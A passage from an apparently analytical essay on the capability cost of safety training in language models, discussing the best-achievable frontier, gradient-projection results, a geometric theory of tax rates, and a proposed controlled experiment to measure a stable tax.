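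A correlation near zero does not rule out a tax either, because opposite effects can cancel. In the agent-safety audit, the within-developer correlations for misalignment safety averaged −0.14, but the individual values, each based on only a few models, ranged from −1.00 to +0.71. Averages of measured taxes can mislead in the same way. If safety training lowers capability by 6 points in half of all models and raises it by 6 points in the other half, the average tax is zero even though half the models have lost capability.

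### Observed results and the best achievable frontier

The fifth premise concerns the best results anyone can get, not the typical ones. With $C_m(s)$ again standing for the best capability that method $m$ reaches at safety level $s$, the frontier over all methods $m$ is

$$C^*(s) = \max_m C_m(s)$$

and the unavoidable tax at that level is $C_0 - C^*(s)$. Published results are points on or below this frontier. A line fitted through them describes average practice, including poor practice.

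Sun and colleagues' tests of their gradient projection method, which requires a current estimate of the directions to protect, show the difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with preference optimization and varied how often they refreshed that estimate.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training without projection | 63.6 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
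| Projection, never refreshed | 65.1 | 60.8 | 74.9 |
| Projection, refreshed every 10 steps | 65.0 | 61.9 | 72.9 |
| Projection, refreshed every 5 steps | 72.6 | 63.4 | 72.8 |
| Projection, refreshed every 2 steps | 80.6 | 59.9 | 72.4 |

StrongReject and IFEval scores have a correlation of −0.47 across the five trained versions. But the version refreshed every 5 steps beats three of the other four on both tests, so the losses in those three were avoidable. The only trade-off along the observed frontier is in moving from a refresh every 5 steps to one every 2, which gains 8 points of safety and loses 3.5 points on IFEval.

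Even this small frontier is uncertain. The IFEval scores are consistent with a test of 541 prompts, so the gap between 63.2 and 63.4 is a single prompt, and differences of two or three points could be due to chance. If MMLU replaces IFEval as the capability test, the version refreshed every 5 steps no longer beats the one without projection. Sun and colleagues don't claim their method is the best possible outside the settings they tested. They also list causes of the tax that the method doesn't address, such as poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals.

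Defenders of the fifth premise can point out that some low-tax methods achieve less safety. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning and safety together by reinforcement learning and projects the safety update so that, for small enough steps, it can't reduce the reasoning objective. The paper acknowledges that when the two goals conflict severely, the projection can remove much of the safety update. A method like this could have no tax because it made the model only slightly safer.

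That reply doesn't show that the premise holds in general, because several methods have kept most of a model's capability at high levels of safety. If Fu and colleagues are right to blame imitation, much of the tax comes from one kind of training rather than from safety itself. It is still unclear whether some tax remains at the highest levels of safety. Results so far can only put an upper limit on the unavoidable tax, and a better method could lower that limit.

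### Young's geometry of the frontier

Young tries to derive the frontier's shape from a model's internal structure. As before, $\alpha$ is the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction. $B$ is the furthest that training can shift the model's internal state. The largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ available with a capability change of $\Delta_C$ is then

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

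With capability held fixed, the largest gain is $B\sin\alpha$. In terms of the tax rate $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$, that is

$$\Delta_S^{\text{free}} = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

Take $B = 10$ and an angle of 120°, which means that safety and capability point partly in opposite directions. The tax rate is 0.25, and the equation gives these combinations:

| Capability change | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.66 |
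| −1 | 9.12 |
| −2 | 9.49 |
| −5 | 10.00 |

So at a tax rate of 0.25, a developer can get 87% of the possible safety gain without losing any capability. Gaining the last 1.34 units of safety means losing 5 units of capability, and the loss per unit grows toward the end. A tax rate of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean losing a quarter of a capability point per safety point. If the theory is right, a developer has to give up capability only when it wants more safety than this loss-free amount.

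At 60° the tax rate is also 0.25. The safety gains are the same as in the table, but the capability changes are 0, +1, +2 and +5, so maximum safety comes with a capability gain. Anyone using the theory to predict a tax should report the cosine itself along with $\tau$.

Young also divides the tax rate into two parts. One comes from intrinsic overlap between safety and a capability, which the data and the task determine. The other arises because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated features overlap by accident. If $m'$ capabilities overlap with safety only by accident, their directions are random, and the model's width is $d$, then on average

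$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

If $\tau_0 = 0.09$ and $m' = 20$, the rate is about 0.11 at a width of 1,000 and 0.092 at 10,000, and it approaches 0.09 as width grows. But if the number of accidentally overlapping capabilities grows in proportion to width, $m'/d$ stays constant and the rate doesn't fall in larger models.

Young expects persuasive writing and chemistry to overlap intrinsically with safety, because persuasion and manipulation use much the same skills and a chemist's knowledge also covers dangerous compounds. Young expects arithmetic and translation to overlap with safety only by accident. These guesses are plausible, and researchers can test them by measuring the angles in models of increasing width and checking which tax rates level off above zero.

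The theory has several assumptions:

- Safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions inside the model.
- Changes are small enough that those directions stay put during training.
- One average shift represents the effect of training on all inputs, which leaves out deliberate attacks.
- The chosen safety direction captures the kind of safety that people want.

Young measured no angles and reports no experiments. Earlier results fit the geometry, but Young says they would also fit many similar theories and doesn't count them as evidence. Young attributes the large reasoning losses to mechanisms shared between reasoning and safety, which looks doubtful because Chen and colleagues found in their study of safety neurons that the neurons for reasoning were largely separate.

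Young proposes measuring the angles before safety training and checking whether capabilities with higher tax rates lose more. This assumes that losses are proportional to $\tau$, but in this geometry a push of length $B$ straight along the safety direction changes capability by $B\cos\alpha$. The test should therefore compare losses with the signed cosine. If the predicted order held across many models, developers could find out which skills to protect before paying for a training run.

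### An experiment that could identify a stable tax

Researchers often can't get a version of a model without safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) approximated one for each of four large models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, by removing the direction inside the finished model that controls refusal. This is a sensible way to estimate how much refusal reduces capability, but a poor way to measure the effect of safety training as a whole. If the training had made a model worse at algebra, removing the refusal direction would probably not reverse that, and both versions would do equally badly.

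A better experiment would start from models saved before safety training and train two copies of each, one on safety data and a control on the same amount of harmless data with answers of similar length and format. The DirectRefusal experiments had no such control. *LeakScale* uses matched copies in this way so that the general effects of fine-tuning appear in both copies and cancel.

The researchers would then cross this comparison with everything else that might change the answer:

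- **Base models:** at least ten, from different developers and of different sizes.
- **Methods:** several kinds of safety training, including the best low-tax ones, each with its own control.
- **Seeds:** at least three for each combination.
- **Evaluation settings:** several prompt formats and scoring rules, with both copies tested in all of them.

Ten bases, three methods, two copies and three seeds make 180 training runs. The researchers would save checkpoints throughout and compare capability at a safety level $s^*$ chosen in advance, with a limit on over-refusal so that a model can't qualify by refusing everything. For base $b$, method $m$, seed $r$ and setting $k$, the loss is

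$$L_{bmrk} = C^{\text{control}}_{bmrk} - C^{\text{safe}}_{bmrk}(s^*)$$

where the control copy has had as much training as the safety-trained copy needed to reach $s^*$. Some runs will never get there. The researchers should report those as failures of the method, since dropping them would bring back the selection problem, this time in favour of models that are easy to make safe.

Suppose one method lowers capability by 5 points on average over ten bases, the true losses have a standard deviation of 3 points across bases, and random differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average loss is about 2.6 to 7.4 points, so this method has a tax. The prediction interval for a new base is about −2.2 to 12.2 points, so the tax wouldn't meet the highest grade of stability, even though only about one base in twenty would have no true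 loss.

To test the fifth premise, the researchers would also pick the method with the smallest loss on half of the bases and measure its loss on the other half, because the method that does best in a noisy comparison usually looks better than it is. A loss that stayed clearly above zero on new bases and in every setting would be good evidence of a stable tax among the methods tested. An interval for the loss entirely within one point of zero would show that no tax of practical size is necessary at that level of safety.

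No published study seems to combine all these features. University researchers could run the experiment on open models with a few billion parameters, but in earlier work the effects of training changed sign between small and large models. Developers of the largest models would therefore have to repeat at least part of the experiment on their own systems, where even one matched pair of training runs can be very expensive.
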